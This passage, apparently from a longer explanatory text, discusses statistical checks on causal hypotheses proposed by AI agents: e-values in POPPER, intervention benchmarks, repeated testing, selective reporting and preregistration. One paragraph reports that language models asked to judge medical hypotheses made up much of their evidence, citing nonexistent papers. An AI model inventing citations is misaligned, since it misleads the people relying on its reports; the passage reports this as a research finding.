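For p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05, it gives 5, 2.5 and about 2.24, whose product is about 28. The threshold for a 5 per cent error rate is 1/0.05 = 20, so the system would reject the null hypothesis. If the product reached 20 more than 5 per cent of the time under a true null hypothesis, its average would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, the maximum the definition allows.

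The same limit applies if the agent decides after every experiment whether to continue. In the example, the product is only 12.5 after two experiments, so the agent may run a third without inflating the error rate. Running more experiments isn't enough alone to succeed, because any p-value above 0.25 reduces the product. This flexibility reduces power somewhat, since a single experiment would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20. Fisher's method gives stronger evidence for the same three results, a combined p-value of 0.0014, but assumes that the p-values are independent and that the researcher fixed the number of experiments in advance.

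In the published ZAP70 example, three experiments gave p-values of 1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047, and a fourth failed to run. The reported product of the e-values is 30.8. The three completed experiments alone would give about 61, so the system apparently counted the failed one as an e-value of 0.5.

Huang, Jin and colleagues measured error rates on one collection of published findings from several fields and two sets of hypotheses about genes. They allowed an error rate of 10 per cent, so the threshold was 10. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data tables.

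| Version | False hypotheses validated | True hypotheses validated |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8–10% | 58–64% |
| Without the relevance check in step 2 | 13–34% | 61–90% |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 17–31% | 65–80% |
| With the weaker model Claude 3.5 Haiku (two of the three collections) | 23–78% | 84% |

The statistical guarantee depends on how well the agents do their jobs. If POPPER examined 100 hypotheses, 60 of them false, and validated 10 per cent of the false ones and 60 per cent of the true ones, it would validate 6 false hypotheses and 24 true ones. A user who discarded everything below the threshold would lose the other 16 true hypotheses.

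These error rates do not include errors from confounding, because shuffling the data removes confounding, as it does in a placebo test. On the invented leaderboard without budgets, the main null hypothesis, that filtering does not affect scores, is true. If an agent tested whether filtered and unfiltered models have the same average score, the 12-point difference alone would raise the e-value far beyond any usual threshold, and the system would validate a false causal claim. The relevance check should reject this experiment, because the main null hypothesis does not imply equal averages when there is a confounder, but shuffled data cannot show how often it would. In the ZAP70 example, one accepted experiment tested whether the gene's activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues. The activity of genes in the same immune cells would correlate even if none of them affected the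 others.

### Checking agents' hypotheses by intervention

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests agents' causal claims more directly. Its benchmark contains 15 artificial data sets, each generated by a hidden structural causal model with over 50 visible variables. An agent sees the observational data and proposes causal hypotheses, such as "more than 47 days since the last purchase raises the probability that a customer leaves by six percentage points". The evaluator then intervenes on the hidden model and compares the result with the claim.

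| Method | Proposed hypotheses that the intervention did not support |
|---|---|
| HypAgent, the study's own agent | 53% |
| Claude Code | 69% |
| AutoDiscovery | 79% |
| Language model that could not run code | 82% |
| ReAct | 91% |

Each rejection rate is the share of a method's own distinct proposals that were rejected. The null hypothesis is the agent's full claim, including its direction, conditions and size, and the size must be within 10 per cent of the true effect. A claim of six percentage points is therefore wrong if the true effect is seven. Many of the rejected proposals may have named a real cause but described its effect incorrectly. All these methods used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models may do better.

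HypAgent looks for conditions that change an effect, adjusts for possible confounders, and drops claims that fail these checks. Without this refinement step, the share of supported proposals fell from 47 to 16 per cent. Checks on observational data can therefore remove many bad hypotheses, at least when the data include the important confounders. Even with the checks, about half of the surviving claims failed when tested by intervention.

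Asking a language model for its opinion is a weaker test. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, asked eight models whether the medical literature supports each of 17 causal hypotheses. Clinicians had judged 11 of these supported and 6 unsupported. Most of the models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but each of the eight rejected only one to three of the unsupported ones. Their power, as defined in the opening example, was therefore between 17 and 50 per cent. Six cases are too few for precise rates, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The models also made up much of their evidence. Even for Gemini Pro, which cited the most real papers, 20 of 48 citations were to papers that do not exist.

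### Testing until something passes

Repeated testing increases the number of false rejections. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes how regulators monitor new drugs and vaccines by reanalysing medical records as they arrive, for example every month. Ten evenly spaced analyses of the growing data, each at the 5 per cent level, have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Sequential tests correct for this by using a stricter significance threshold for each analysis. They do not correct for confounding, which becomes more likely to trigger an alarm as the data grow, so the monitoring also needs negative controls.

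A researcher who wants her causal model to pass may instead be tempted to change the graph whenever it fails and test again. Suppose each wrong graph has a 28 per cent chance of passing, as on the leaderboard with 1,000 models when filtering really adds 2 points. If she tests five wrong graphs and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.72⁵, or 81 per cent.

Some automated systems revise graphs in this way by design. In *CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes adding, deleting or reversing arrows, and the system accepts a change only if it improves the graph's fit after a penalty for complexity, which discourages unnecessary arrows. The data include interventions, which help to separate equivalent graphs. This can be a good way to find a graph, but the final graph's fit to the same data is not an independent test of it.

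*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses new experiments instead. Its agent keeps several causal models, chooses an intervention whose outcome they predict differently, and records each prediction before seeing the result. The agent may then revise the models to fit the result, but it discards any revision that contradicts an earlier experiment. The next experiment tests the revised models.

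Researchers who cannot run new experiments can revise the graph on one part of the data and test the final version once on the rest. After its registered prediction failed, *Before the Choice* declared its test set used up and ruled out using it to select new methods. Holding back data for a final test reduces power. If the analyst keeps 400 of the leaderboard's 1,000 models for that test, her chance of detecting a 2-point effect of filtering falls from 72 to 36 per cent.

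If authors report only the hypotheses that survive testing, readers see a rejection rate of zero whether the tests were strong or weak. In the opening example with 50 per cent power, they would see 68 surviving hypotheses and could not tell that 30 were false.

In medicine, Schuemie and colleagues used software to extract 59,196 effect estimates from the abstracts of observational studies and found signs of selection. Small and null effects were largely missing, and the estimates had a sharp cut-off at p = 0.05. The 17,718 estimates from their own depression study, which they published in full, had no such cut-off. The software read only abstracts, so it would have missed any less exciting estimates that authors reported in the body of the paper, but readers who rely on abstracts would get the same distorted picture either way.

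Publishing every result is one remedy, and registration makes it easier to check whether researchers have done so. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the researchers saved their main predictions in files with timestamps and digital fingerprints before collecting the data. The fingerprints show whether the files have changed, but not whether the researchers wrote other predictions that they didn't report. The paper acknowledges that these records were kept locally, not in a public registry. *Objective study validity diagnostics* proposes that medical researchers also specify in advance the checks their study must pass, including one on the errors in its negative controls, so that they can't wait to see the main result before deciding how much bias is acceptable.

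*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, also requires replication. It counts a hypothesis as supported only if the test rejects the null hypothesis in two complete runs, after a correction for multiple testing. If the runs are independent and each has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, both will give a false positive only 0.25 per cent of the time. But a test with 72 per cent power will detect a real effect in both runs only 52 per cent of the time. Both runs also use the same questions, so a badly worded question can distort both results.
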